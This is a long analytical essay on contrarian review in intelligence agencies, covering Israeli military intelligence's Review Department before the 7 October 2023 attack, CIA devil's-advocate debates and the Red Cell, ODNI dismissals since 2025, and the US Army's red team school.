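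The department's head had chosen the subject himself, written to national leaders and spoken to Aman's director in person, but the assessment did not change. According to Kuperwasser, Yaron Finkelman, the general in charge of Southern Command, also had doubts, and about two weeks before the attack he asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. Aman gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in the Research Division, who concluded that there was no reason to change the assessment. If "two weeks" is accurate, Finkelman made his request around 23 September, between the department's two notes. Aman had the assessment checked by the people who had written it, although it had an office for re-examining assessments that was already disputing this one.

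### How far to trust the account

The account of the notes is based on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, almost two months after the attack, when everyone in Aman had a strong motive to remember having doubts. The dates, meetings and distribution are probably right, because many recipients could have contradicted him. His summary of the argument is less reliable, because people who know how events turned out tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were and can forget the qualifications.

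Two well-informed writers also contradict him, or at least overlook him. Kuperwasser writes that it isn't known whether the Review Department dissented from the researchers on Hamas, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, only individuals of junior rank challenged the view that Hamas was deterred. Both wrote in 2025 or later, well after the letter.

They may have missed the report or distrusted it. Or they may not have counted the department's notes as dissent, since its head is supposed to disagree. Kuperwasser similarly says the department lost influence over the years because its readers knew an opposite assessment did not necessarily reflect what its writers believed. The officer's letter reads as though he meant all of it, but unless he told his readers so, they could not easily tell whether he was giving his own view or disagreeing because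 it was his job.

### What the warning left out

Even by the officer's own account, the warning was not very specific. A "confrontation" could mean a few days of rocket fire, riots at the border fence, a kidnapping or an invasion, and "soon" is not a date. The argument he recalled was about Hamas's motives, and the reported parts of his letter contain nothing about where its fighters would cross, how many there would be or what they would do. A commander who accepted every word might have prepared for rockets and a small raid. According to a Nordot wire report on Israeli intelligence before the attack, the worst case then under consideration was a few dozen attackers entering Israel at three points. On 7 October thousands crossed, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Extra troops on the border would still have helped, but the notes gave no reason to plan for an attack on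 that scale.

Later evidence partly supports the officer's view of the motive. Israeli troops recovered minutes of a Hamas meeting on 2 October 2023, five days before the attack. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, told his commanders that the Saudi agreement was making significant progress and that only an "extraordinary act" would derail it. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *The Israel-Saudi Arabia Normalization* also treats the prospect of an agreement as a motive for the attack, based on documents from Gaza.

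But Hamas had been planning the attack for years. Versions of its plan, which the Israeli army code-named "Jericho's Walls", reached Israeli intelligence in 2018 and 2022. The Saudi talks may help explain the attack's timing, but they can't explain why Hamas had built the means to carry it out. If the talks had stalled, an analyst who reasoned only from them could have concluded that the danger was over.

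### The warnings of Sergeant "V"

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as "V", had detail that the department's notes lacked. She had been following Hamas's exercises and had come to believe they were rehearsals for a real operation. When a senior officer told her that her scenario sounded imaginary, she stood by it. Israel National News, citing the public broadcaster Kan, describes a warning from the unit that is almost certainly hers. Its writer doubted that Hamas would hold so large an exercise for "something imaginary", and listed the numbers of officers and soldiers taking part, their vehicles and the actions they practised, which included shooting down aircraft, taking over Israeli towns and killing soldiers. In an email shortly before the attack, V wrote that the plan no longer existed only on paper.

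Others in Israeli intelligence had similar information. On 19 September, two days before the Review Department's first note, Unit 8200 circulated a document inside the Gaza Division, the army formation that guarded the border. The document set out Hamas's plans to attack bases and communities and take up to 250 hostages, according to a Kan report relayed by the South China Morning Post. About two months before the attack, according to Bar-Joseph, the head of the section on raids in the division's intelligence branch noticed that Hamas's training resembled Jericho's Walls.

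| | Review Department | Unit 8200 document | Sergeant V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Saudi talks and the Palestinian Authority's recovery | Hamas's plans | Hamas's exercises |
| What to expect | A confrontation, soon | Attacks on bases and communities, with hostages | An operation to take over towns and kill soldiers |
| Readers | Senior military and political leaders | The Gaza Division | A small group of intelligence officers |

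The department offered a reason why Hamas might attack soon, and V and her colleagues knew how Hamas was training to do it. Together, the two warnings would have made a much stronger case than either did alone. But the department had two officers and authority over only the Research Division's assessments, while the best evidence for its argument was circulating among signals analysts and at a divisional headquarters.

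Bar-Joseph writes that the division's intelligence officer called the scenario of a wide attack pompous and not serious, and did not present it to the chief of staff during a visit about a month before the war. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, who held that post on 7 October, gives a different account. After the army moved to dismiss him, he petitioned a court in March 2026 to block the dismissal. The court rejected his claims, and his filing became public in October 2026. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) describes his dispute with the army over an unnamed Unit 8200 sergeant whose role matches V's.

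Amidror says that the sergeant found the exercise because he had told the unit to look for Hamas's training. He quotes an email telling her that he wanted to raise the assessment, not bring it down, and that they were "at the beginning of the process". He says that he initiated a discussion to challenge the division's assumptions about a raid, and that a summary of the meeting circulated as far as the chief of staff's level. But he did not invite the sergeant or let her present her assessment, and the division commander heard about the intelligence only later. Amidror acknowledges that the discussion was scheduled for after the autumn holidays. Hamas attacked on the last day of those holidays. The scheduling is hard to reconcile with his claim that a summary circulated, unless the summary came from an earlier meeting.

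His defence is self-interested, and the army maintains that he bears personal responsibility for failures on the night before the attack and earlier. His emails are still useful evidence of how a warning can stall even when nobody suppresses it. An officer can thank the person who raises it, agree that it deserves study and schedule a meeting that turns out to be too late.

Kuperwasser thinks V should have used Aman's "Another Opinion" procedure. She sent her warnings to a narrow list, and nobody filed a formal dissenting paper before 7 October. He argues that a formal paper from her would have reached senior officers, who would have had to respond. That may be too hopeful, because the Review Department's notes did reach senior officers and there is little sign that anyone responded. But V's evidence was much better than the department's, and some of the people on a longer list might have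 known how to act on it.

Either warning would have been more useful if it had named the signs that should trigger an alert. Shin Bet had got Israeli SIM cards into Hamas's hands, expecting Hamas to activate them before a ground attack. Tamir Hayman, a former director of Aman, compared their activation to a red button that "screams war". Hamas activated SIM cards in the hours before it attacked, but no senior commander ordered the border forces onto alert. Amit Saar, who then headed the Research Division, later said that he could not have changed his view of Hamas in one night, despite the information coming in. This is a good reason to issue a challenge early and agree in advance on what would confirm it. Aman had developed a list of warning signs and a daily discussion of them after 1973, but Kuperwasser believes that both had fallen out of use long before 2023.

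### What the inquiries found

On 26 February 2025 the army gave journalists a summary of its investigation into how it had understood the threat from Gaza. As quoted by Bar-Joseph, the investigators described an "absence of criticism, doubt and debate" in the culture of intelligence research. They identified several times when new information or events could have led Aman to question its view of Hamas. They also found that Aman had lacked important information for years, including about Hamas's strategy and its decision to attack.

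Bar-Joseph infers that nobody in the Research Division openly disagreed. The few dissenters he knows of were V, another Unit 8200 sergeant called "P" and the soldiers who watched the border through cameras. He contrasts this with 1973, when several branch heads in Aman's research organisation thought war was coming. Albert Sudai, who headed the political section on Egypt, spent the last week before the war trying to convince anyone who would listen. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), Bar-Joseph sums up the difference as "intolerable conformity at the top of the military", which apparently extended to lower levels. If he is right, the Review Department had a harder task in 2023 than it would have had in 1973, because it had few potential allies among the analysts.

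Most of the retired officers Shapira interviewed recalled that Aman's commanders felt people were becoming less willing to voice unpopular opinions. The commanders thought this applied mainly to organisational matters, and assumed that everyone would still say what they believed on professional questions. In June 2023 Kuperwasser, who was outside Aman, published a paper urging Israel to demilitarise Gaza. When he took the argument to decision-makers, they told him that all the professionals, without exception, were convinced that Hamas was deterred. They took the analysts' agreement as proof, but it may partly have reflected the analysts' reluctance to disagree.

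A panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed the army's investigations and reported in November 2025. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* that the panel judged many of them inadequate. It also found that the army had not investigated some subjects at all, chief among them its handling of the Jericho's Walls intelligence. The first inquiries had therefore not examined the material that best supported the dissenters.

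Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to fill the gap, with five former senior officers and a two-month deadline. The team could not recommend dismissing anyone. In July 2026 Numa described the inquiry as still under way and criticised the reliance on technology instead of a professional understanding of Hamas's language and culture. Zamir's own list of lessons includes strengthening "professional processes" in Aman, which could include a stronger right of challenge but does not specify one.

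The investigators have also struggled to establish who was supposed to warn of an attack from Gaza. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies that were partly responsible: the intelligence staffs of the division and of Southern Command, the Research Division, and two parts of Shin Bet. Amidror told the court that warning of war was not a division's job, while the army insists that it was part of his role. When the Mossad's September paper became public, the agency responded by pointing to how responsibilities are divided among the services. Having several competing bodies was meant to give Israel more chances to notice a mistake, but it also meant that each could assume the job belonged to another.

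An outside commission could ask who read the department's two notes and what they did next. Zamir has called for an external inquiry. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, so has Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, who described the attack as a preventable failure. When Zamir appointed Numa, Netanyahu's government was rejecting a state commission, arguing that an inquiry should wait until after the war and that a panel appointed by the head of the Supreme Court would be biased.

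### How often a contrarian needs to be right

The Review Department's former heads accept that it is seldom right, but say that a single success would justify having it. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, made the classic objection in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that when someone routinely argues against the prevailing view, listeners learn to discount the argument and give the challenge that matters the same polite hearing as all the others.

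A review office can be wrong in most of its challenges and still help identify mistaken assessments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an intelligence service issues 100 assessments, 5 of which are wrong, and its review office challenges 40 of them, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. The office is mistaken in 36 of its 40 challenges. But an assessment it challenges has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 5 per cent for all assessments and about 1.7 per cent (1 in 60) for those it leaves alone.

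Suppose that precautions cost C and avert a loss of L if the assessment is wrong. Acting on a challenge pays on average when 0.10 × L is greater than C, so the loss must be more than ten times the cost. Without the office, a commander who knew only that 5 per cent of assessments were wrong would need a loss more than twenty times the cost. A challenge therefore changes the decision when the loss is between ten and twenty times the cost. Below ten, precautions aren't worth taking even after a challenge. Above twenty, a commander without the office should take precautions on every assessment, while a commander with the office can still save money by skipping them in some cases where it raises no challenge.

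The result depends on how selective the office is:

| Invented office | Assessments challenged | Wrong ones among them | Chance of error after a challenge | Loss needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 10 | 3 | 30% | More than 3.3 times the cost |
| As in the example | 40 | 4 | 10% | More than 10 times the cost |
| Challenges everything | 100 | 5 | 5% | More than 20 times the cost |

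The last row illustrates Betts's objection with numbers. An office that challenges every assessment catches every error, but its challenges don't help readers tell which assessments are wrong. The selective office's challenges are far more persuasive, but it misses two of the five errors, and one of those might be the failure to predict a surprise attack.

The former heads' argument omits the burden of taking precautions. Two officers' salaries are trivial compared with a war, but a commander who acts on all 40 challenges takes precautions 40 times, and 36 of those turn out to be unnecessary. If only one of the four correct challenges averts a loss, acting on all 40 is worthwhile only if that loss is more than 40 times the burden of acting once. The loss would easily be that large when the precaution is keeping a ship's defences switched on, but less obviously so when it is calling up thousands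 of reservists, which disrupts the economy and may alarm the other side into attacking.

False alarms also make people less willing to act on the next warning. In April 1973 excellent sources told Israel that Egypt and Syria would attack in the middle of May. Both countries had planned to, but Syria asked for a delay. Bar-Joseph writes that when no war came, Aman's analysts became even more certain that Egypt would not fight. Although the April warning was well founded, it made the warnings that autumn less credible.

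A commander can respond to a challenge without mobilising the army, and the easiest response is to look for more evidence. After reading the Review Department's notes in late September 2023, somebody could have asked Unit 8200 what Hamas had been practising lately. Answering would have taken several people a few hours, and V already had the answer. A 10 per cent chance that the official assessment is wrong easily justifies such a search, and the results could then help the commander decide whether to take larger measures.

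### The challenges nobody hears about

The published cases can't show how often the department is right, because nobody chose them at random. In the invented example, a former head of the office could write truthfully about three of the four correct challenges, leave out the 36 mistaken ones, and give readers the impression that the office was always right. The Israeli cases come largely from people who worked in the department, who naturally remember the arguments that events later proved right. Correct warnings are also more likely to be found, because people look for a letter that predicted a missile strike after a ship is hit, but nobody looks for letters about strikes that never happened.

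The selection of cases can also make the department look less influential than it is, because most of the famous ones are cases in which Aman rejected its challenge and something bad happened. When analysts accept a correction to a draft, there is no dispute to write about.

The most useful missing fact about September 2023 is how often the department had given the same warning before. Its readers had some excuse for ignoring two more notes if it had predicted a confrontation with Hamas every few months since 2021, but the notes should have caused alarm if they were the first of their kind in years. The former heads say formal papers arguing the opposite case were rare, which suggests the notes were unusual but does not prove it. With a dated register of every challenge, stating what the department expected to happen and by when, Aman could calculate how often the department was right. A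 director could also use it to check whether the latest objection was routine or unusual.

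## How US intelligence debated and adopted formal challenge

American analysts also failed to foresee the war of October 1973. Two days before it began, the US intelligence agencies jointly reported that major fighting was unlikely, and on the day of the attack the CIA wrote in its bulletin that a military adventure "would be suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, heading the CIA and coordinating the other agencies. That autumn he told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the failure was one of analysis. Kissinger had already said that the agencies' problem was less a lack of facts than how they interpreted them. Colby proposed a remedy in little detail, writing, "Somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge."

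In 1973, Colby dissolved the Office of National Estimates, which had been something close to a devil's advocate office. It drafted National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint judgments, and a board of senior officials questioned every draft. In practice, one or more board members acted as devil's advocate. *Intelligence Analysis and the CIA* (Roman, 2026) treats the office's closure as a turning point in the agency's history. Colby's new national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject, had no drafting staff, so they borrowed analysts whose main job was to report the day's events. Colby's reviewers thought this left fewer chances for anyone to question the accepted view.

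### What the managers said in 1974

Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, started experimenting at once. In January 1974 he had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had tried the method three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy. Graham was especially interested in estimates that the agencies approved unanimously year after year. He suggested attaching an "artificial" dissent to them, clearly labelled as such.

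Meanwhile, Colby's Product Review Division, which examined the quality of finished intelligence, studied how to make such challenges permanent and set out the options in a November 1974 paper. It relied mainly on interviews with national intelligence officers and with current and former managers of analysis. Interviewing them was a sensible way to find out whether a new procedure would work in practice, but they were being asked about a procedure that would challenge their own papers.

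Most opposed a permanent institution. Managers said that analysts and their supervisors should question judgments at every stage of drafting, and that a separate body would do this less well. Some thought that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role, an objection psychologists have since tested in the laboratory. Others pointed out that the National Security Council often needed papers on very tight deadlines.

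The complaint about deadlines is fair for a bulletin written overnight. But the October bulletins rested on the assumption that war made no sense for Egypt or Syria, and a challenger could have examined that assumption during the summer.

Managers also worried about how readers would respond. One national intelligence officer asked what anyone could do with a devil's advocate's conclusion except tell policymakers to worry about a position the analysts had no reason to believe. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, thought it would confuse policymakers. But in June 1973 Kissinger had asked Colby for alternative interpretations and said he did not want consensus language. In 1970, though, he had declined to pass a new kind of CIA paper on Soviet weapons to President Nixon because it read too much like a general essay. A policymaker could also respond to a challenge by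 asking for more evidence, as Israeli commanders could have done in September 2023.

The paper's options ranged from a challenger appointed for a single question, through a panel of three or four eminent people, to a new office as large as the national intelligence officers' whole organisation. The division found that the options managers accepted most readily were generally the ones least likely to make a difference. Managers have little reason to object to a challenger who cannot delay a paper or force anyone to defend a judgment. If everyone under review is happy with a proposed office, it may therefore be too weak. But managers' hostility doesn't prove that a design is good, since they can shut an unpopular office out of their meetings.

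### Shryock's outsider and Carver's majority

Richard Shryock, who headed the Product Review Division and had led the inquiry into the October failure, replied to his own staff's paper within days. He thought they had misunderstood the purpose of a challenge, which was mainly to help analysts with three occupational hazards rather than to show policymakers dissenting views. The hazards were analysts' preconceptions, their habit of reinforcing one another's opinions and their absorption in the latest reports. He argued that the challenger should therefore be someone who did not share those preconceptions, was outside the analysts' consensus and did not read all the current intelligence. He thought the challenge would be valuable mainly because of this different perspective, rather than the challenger's knowledge.

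A CIA report of 3 October 1973 illustrates how Shryock's outsider could be good at finding a weak inference but much worse at replacing it. A Syrian officer had explained that his army was massing at the front because it feared an Israeli attack. Someone who knew nothing about Syria could have asked whether an officer would say the same thing if Syria were about to attack. That question requires no expertise, and it weakens the report considerably. But deciding how far to trust the officer, or whether the units at the front were in defensive positions, would have required a specialist.

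Shryock believed the national intelligence officers could run the challenges themselves, "effectively, if not easily", and he did not want a large new office. Carver agreed that the officers should run them, but was much more hostile to anything further. In a February 1975 memo headed "Devilish Advocacy", he wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that assuming they always are is rash and shows a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts.

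This is true, but it is not a good argument against a devil's advocate. Checking the majority view does not require believing that it is usually wrong, just as an auditor does not have to believe that most companies are cheating. Carver partly conceded this, agreeing that the agencies had to be particularly careful with papers on which almost everyone agreed and those where a mistake could be disastrous. But he opposed giving the job of challenging papers to somebody outside his own organisation.

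### The compromise that disappeared

Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise the same month. The national intelligence officers would make sure that papers represented minority views and would report the main disputes to Colby or to the board of agency heads. Carver could also appoint a devil's advocate, normally only for a paper written by several agencies that met one of three conditions:

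- it was unusually significant for US interests and policies;
- it contained clearly controversial judgments;
- it made estimates that would probably have very harmful effects on US policy if they were wrong.

The advocate, a senior officer, would stay with the paper from beginning to end, argue against it and look for other dissenters in the agencies. When an error could do very serious damage, the advocate and the responsible intelligence officer would both report in writing.

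Wilson's conditions would have covered the question of war in October 1973 because the stakes were high. The question would not have qualified as controversial, since the agencies largely agreed. Wilson did not include unanimity as a condition, though Graham's experiments had suggested it. The bigger weakness was that Carver, the procedure's leading opponent, would decide when to appoint an advocate, and he had just explained that he did not want a formal one.

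No decision by Colby has turned up in the declassified files, nor any sign that the agency heads formally discussed the matter again. The project had begun with a demand for an automatic challenge, but it ended without even an optional one. Colby may have thought that the intelligence officers could adopt the useful parts without an order. He also had more urgent problems in 1975, when congressional committees were investigating the CIA, and President Gerald Ford replaced him the following January.

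### Team A and Team B

The next attempt came from outside the agencies and had different motives. In August 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, were arguing that the CIA underestimated the Soviet threat. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. CIA and other government analysts working on the annual estimate formed the A teams. Bush and a committee of the board chose outsiders for the B teams.

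In two of the three contests, on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, the teams worked together constructively and without publicity. In the third, the B team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, moved from military matters to the broad question of Soviet aims. Its members wrote a long polemic against the analysts. Somebody promptly leaked it, and Bush was furious. More than thirty years later, Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote an influential book on analytic method, said the episode still brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

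Team B shows the risk of choosing challengers for their politics. A board that thought the CIA too soft on Moscow helped to choose the critics, who reached the same conclusion. But Bush and the board also chose the other two teams, which did useful work. The difference probably lay in the questions the teams were given. Specialists who disagree about a missile's accuracy can argue over test data, but no measurement could settle what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted, so the critics' politics had more room to influence their answer. An organisation that brings in outside challengers therefore has to word their task as carefully as it chooses the people.

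### The Senior Review Panel

In 1977 the CIA's analysts and the national intelligence officers joined a single new organisation, which had a Senior Review Panel closely resembling the eminent panel described in the 1974 options paper. Its three original members were the former ambassador William Leonhart, a retired general and an academic. They reviewed major papers, especially those with serious policy implications, and were supposed to act as devil's advocate, suggest alternative conclusions and identify questions that needed a full competing analysis.

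The panel had experience and standing, but three people reading finished or nearly finished papers could do little about how analysts had gathered the evidence. In 1982 the head of the National Intelligence Council, the body of national intelligence officers, asked its members whether the agencies should use devil's advocacy more systematically. They replied that the record was mixed but that the method could make analysts examine evidence more thoroughly and make policymakers more aware of uncertainty. They recommended that the regular analysts try it on one or two subjects, although Graham's three trials had taken place eight years earlier.

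Challenges did reach senior readers without a formal office. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Near East analysts sent the agency's director a paper arguing that an Iranian victory over Iraq might serve American interests, because it could moderate the government in Tehran and push Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states closer to Washington. Most observers expected a victorious Iran to export its revolution to Arab states. Managers could have unusual arguments written if they wanted to hear them, but nothing required them to.

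### The CIA Red Cell

Colby's successors created a standing office only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, then director, decided on the evening of 12 September to form a group of contrarians. According to an account reproduced by the blog Isegoria, he told them to "tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, and two colleagues set up the Red Cell the next morning.

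A former member interviewed for WORLD's *Red Cell insider* explains the Red Cell's purpose by imagining an analyst who arrived at headquarters on 10 September 2001 and predicted that terrorists would seize several aircraft. No single report would have proved the analyst right, and the usual standards of evidence would probably have kept the idea out of a finished assessment. The Red Cell's papers were therefore meant to provoke thought, not as authoritative assessments. This was closer to what the Israeli reviewers call alternative thinking than to devil's advocacy.

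The unit was small. Most of its members were experienced CIA analysts, and over the years others joined on loan from elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. It began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. The Belfer Center's *CIA Red Cell* places it inside the Directorate of Intelligence, the part of the CIA that also wrote the regular assessments. Aman's Review Department had a similar position before 1983. Working inside the directorate kept the Red Cell close to the analysts and probably to their sources, but the people who managed those analysts also managed its members' careers. At first, Tenet's personal backing partly made up for this dependence.

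A Red Cell report dated 13 March 2003 is numbered 107, so if the unit numbered its reports in order, it had been producing about six a month. The Review Department's former heads would have considered that far too many for formal papers contradicting an official judgment, but readers could find a Red Cell memo stimulating without having to change the prevailing assessment.

Report 107 and a memo written five days later dealt with the possibility that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would go into exile. The United States invaded Iraq that same week. Neither paper addressed the more important question of whether Iraq had the chemical and biological weapons that the agencies said it had. The Red Cell, the challenge unit at CIA headquarters, may have challenged that judgment elsewhere, but it did not prevent the CIA's worst analytical failure of the decade.

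The Red Cell's memo of 11 March 2010 shows the method at its best, and *Red Team*, the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide to Micah Zenko's book on the subject, recommends it as a model. The Dutch government had just fallen in a dispute over its troops in Afghanistan. The memo questioned whether NATO governments could go on relying on their voters' indifference to the war, an assumption nobody had bothered to defend, and explained how it might fail. WikiLeaks published the memo that month, so outsiders can read it, but there is no public sign that it changed a decision.

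There is better evidence that the CIA tolerated its contrarians. Robert Ovelmen became co-chief of the Red Cell soon after the September 11 attacks and kept the post until he retired. He won the agency's highest award for analysis in 2004, according to the biographical note in *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (The Cipher Brief, 2026), an article he co-wrote on the unit's lessons. Leading the Red Cell evidently didn't ruin his career, though he was already near retirement.

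The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, also created a devil's advocate post after the attacks. Too little of the post's work is public to judge what difference it made.

### What the law requires

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wanted the agencies to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The director must establish a process for alternative analysis, the US term for methods that test a judgment against other explanations, and make a person or body responsible for it. The agencies must then carry out such analysis "as appropriate". In 2005 the commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons went further and called for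 a formal system of contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It said these groups should not only take harder lines than the analysts, as Team B had.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, turned the law into rules for analysts. Under one of its standards, analysts should include alternative analysis where appropriate and, where possible, use structured techniques such as comparing rival hypotheses with the evidence. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, writes in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that the latest version also strengthens protection for dissent, including footnotes for minority views. She adds that the same reforms created an analytic ombudsman, who hears complaints of bias or political pressure.

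These duties have produced training courses, manuals and specialists who help analysts to use the techniques, but it is less clear that they have produced much real challenge. An analyst who is sure that a neighbour's troops are only exercising can write a full assessment saying so, add that an attack "cannot be ruled out", and claim to have considered the alternative. Nobody has looked for evidence of an attack, and the analyst has reviewed their own judgment. Wilson's forgotten compromise was stricter because it called for a second officer and a written report whenever an error could be very damaging.

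A stronger law might specify when an independent challenge is required and oblige the director to answer it. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 surprised the agencies despite the existing rules, so those rules are not sufficient, though they may have prevented other mistakes.

Curlee sees another weakness in the directive: it applies to analysts but not to the leaders who can suppress their work. She recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop before a call with the president and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising. She printed the altered version. A rule requiring her to consider alternatives would not have helped, because she already had the right evidence but lacked the rank to keep it in the briefing.

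### Dismissals and cuts since 2025

A more serious case arose twenty years later, when the Trump administration wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. A finding that it had would have given the administration grounds to use a wartime law from 1798. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government had not. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the judgment, and the chair refused. Defense One (2025) reported that Gabbard dismissed two of the council's senior officials in May. The Washington Times (2026) identifies them as Michael Collins, the acting chair, and Maria Langan-Riekhof, the vice chair.

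In August 2025, Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave a different reason for the removals. Its *Fact Sheet* says that she removed the council's former leaders for leaking classified information. Curlee was closely involved, having passed the original question to the council, and she strongly opposes what Gabbard did. But her explanation fits the sequence of events, and the fact sheet gives no evidence for the leaking charge.

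In this dispute the council was stating the agencies' official view, which contradicted the president's, and not acting as a contrarian. That makes the case more worrying for a devil's advocate, because if the council's chair can lose the job over an assessment that has gone through every normal procedure, an officer whose view has no such backing is at even greater risk. In Aman the danger to the Review Department came mainly from the director, while in Washington the danger also came from the politicians above the directors.

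The August 2025 cuts then removed two sources of outside or long-range thinking. Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a report on global trends every four years, and the External Research Council, which brought in outside advisers. ODNI called both partisan. The council resembled Shryock's idea of using people without the analysts' habits, but Gabbard's office called its members political appointees who brought in their own biases, which critics had once said of Team B. Officials said the futures group's draft report broke the standards of good analysis by promoting an agenda that "ran counter to" the president's priorities. The draft may also have been badly argued, but conflict with those priorities is not a flaw in method. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) described the closures as coming alongside a wider crackdown on dissent.

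CIA Director John Ratcliffe applied the same standards to past work. He reopened the assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, and Curlee accepts that his review found real problems, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. In February 2026 the CIA retracted finished papers, 19 by Curlee's count and some more than a decade old, that Ratcliffe said fell short of its standards of impartiality. Re-examining old judgments is a proper task for a review office, and some of the papers may have deserved it. But unlike a devil's advocate's critique, a retraction withdraws the original paper, and analysts who see that happen may respond more by avoiding risky subjects than by taking greater care with evidence.

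Gabbard resigned in June 2026. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 people within days. Jay Clayton took over in August and has been reversing some of his predecessors' decisions. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Clayton wants the office to return to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, and that he has disbanded a team Gabbard created to declassify old files. It isn't clear whether he will restore the groups Gabbard abolished.

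The Red Cell probably still exists, because it belongs to the CIA and the cuts at the office of the director of national intelligence did not apply to it. The current size and influence of the Red Cell and of the Defense Intelligence Agency's devil's advocate are not public. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director lost his job after the agency's assessments of bomb damage in Iran contradicted the president. The ombudsman was still in place in July 2026, but inside the office of the director of national intelligence, where a complaint may have to go through the people accused in it. Langan-Riekhof, one of Ovelmen's co-authors on the Red Cell's lessons, is now at Stanford University studying how to prepare for strategic surprise.

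Curlee wants Congress to write the analytic standards into law, let the ombudsman report directly to the intelligence committees and require written notice when a director removes the council's chair. She would also make directors explain any retraction in writing and preserve the dissenting views. These rules would make it harder to punish analysts or withdraw their work quietly, but not necessarily to do so openly. The notice requirement, for example, would not stop a director from removing the chair.

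## The US Army's red team school at Fort Leavenworth

After its troubles in Iraq, the US Army set up the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers how to challenge plans. The school taught from 2006 until the Army stopped funding it in 2021. Many graduates joined small red teams inside ordinary headquarters, where each commander decided how much to use them.

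### From the invasion of Iraq to the first graduates

The Pentagon had used red teams for decades when, in September 2003, the Defense Science Board called their record "mixed at best". Members of its task force had served on red teams and had rarely been told clearly what they were supposed to do. Some teams lost their independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wanted, while others worked so far from the decision that they could be ignored. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military experiment, the organisers promised the officer playing the enemy some freedom of action, then controlled events so that he had none. In another programme, young engineers without access to classified information built devices to defeat US missile defences. Several worked in flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

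One long-running success was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its staff had steady funding, access to details of the submarines and freedom to criticise. They answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could correct the weaknesses they found.

The Board recommended writing a guide to good practice and having experienced red teamers teach red teaming courses at military colleges. It expected a change of culture to matter more than new institutions or "putting someone in charge". But it observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often have cultures hostile to them. A course for majors does little to change the attitudes of the generals who will read their work.

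The school fitted the Board's advice, but the immediate push seems to have come from a Pentagon lessons-learned team. According to Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian from outside government to take the school's leader course, the team blamed the setbacks in Iraq and Afghanistan partly on the military's failure to test its assumptions and on arrogance after earlier successes (*U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University*, Red Team Thinking, 2020). Hoffman adds that the school's name was a cover, meant to hide its purpose from adversaries. Sources date the founding to 2004, 2005 or 2006, perhaps because the Army approved, organised and opened the school in successive years. The first leader class graduated on 18 May 2006 (Richmeier, *Army pilot program graduates students*, 2006).

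Some of the people involved had seen the problem firsthand. William Wallace, who commanded a corps in the invasion, said, "this is not exactly the enemy we war-gamed against". The quotation appears in *Maximize Your Returns* (2026) by Lex Oren, a US Army Reserve officer (not the Oren who wrote on Israeli intelligence). Wallace later ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the school's parent organization, and signed the foreword to the TRADOC booklet *Red Teaming* (about 2008). Kevin Benson, who taught Hoffman's class, had planned the invasion.

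### Courses, skill codes and curriculum

In 2012 the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies offered four courses:

| Course | Length | Times a year | Mainly for | Skill code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team leader | 18 weeks | 2 | Majors to colonels | 7G |
| "Stop-gap" leader | 9 weeks | 4 | The same ranks, with priority for units about to deploy | 7G |
| Red team member | 6 weeks | 4 | Captains and above, some other ranks and civilians | 7J |
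| Practitioner | 2 weeks | 2 | Staff in organisations without a red team | None |

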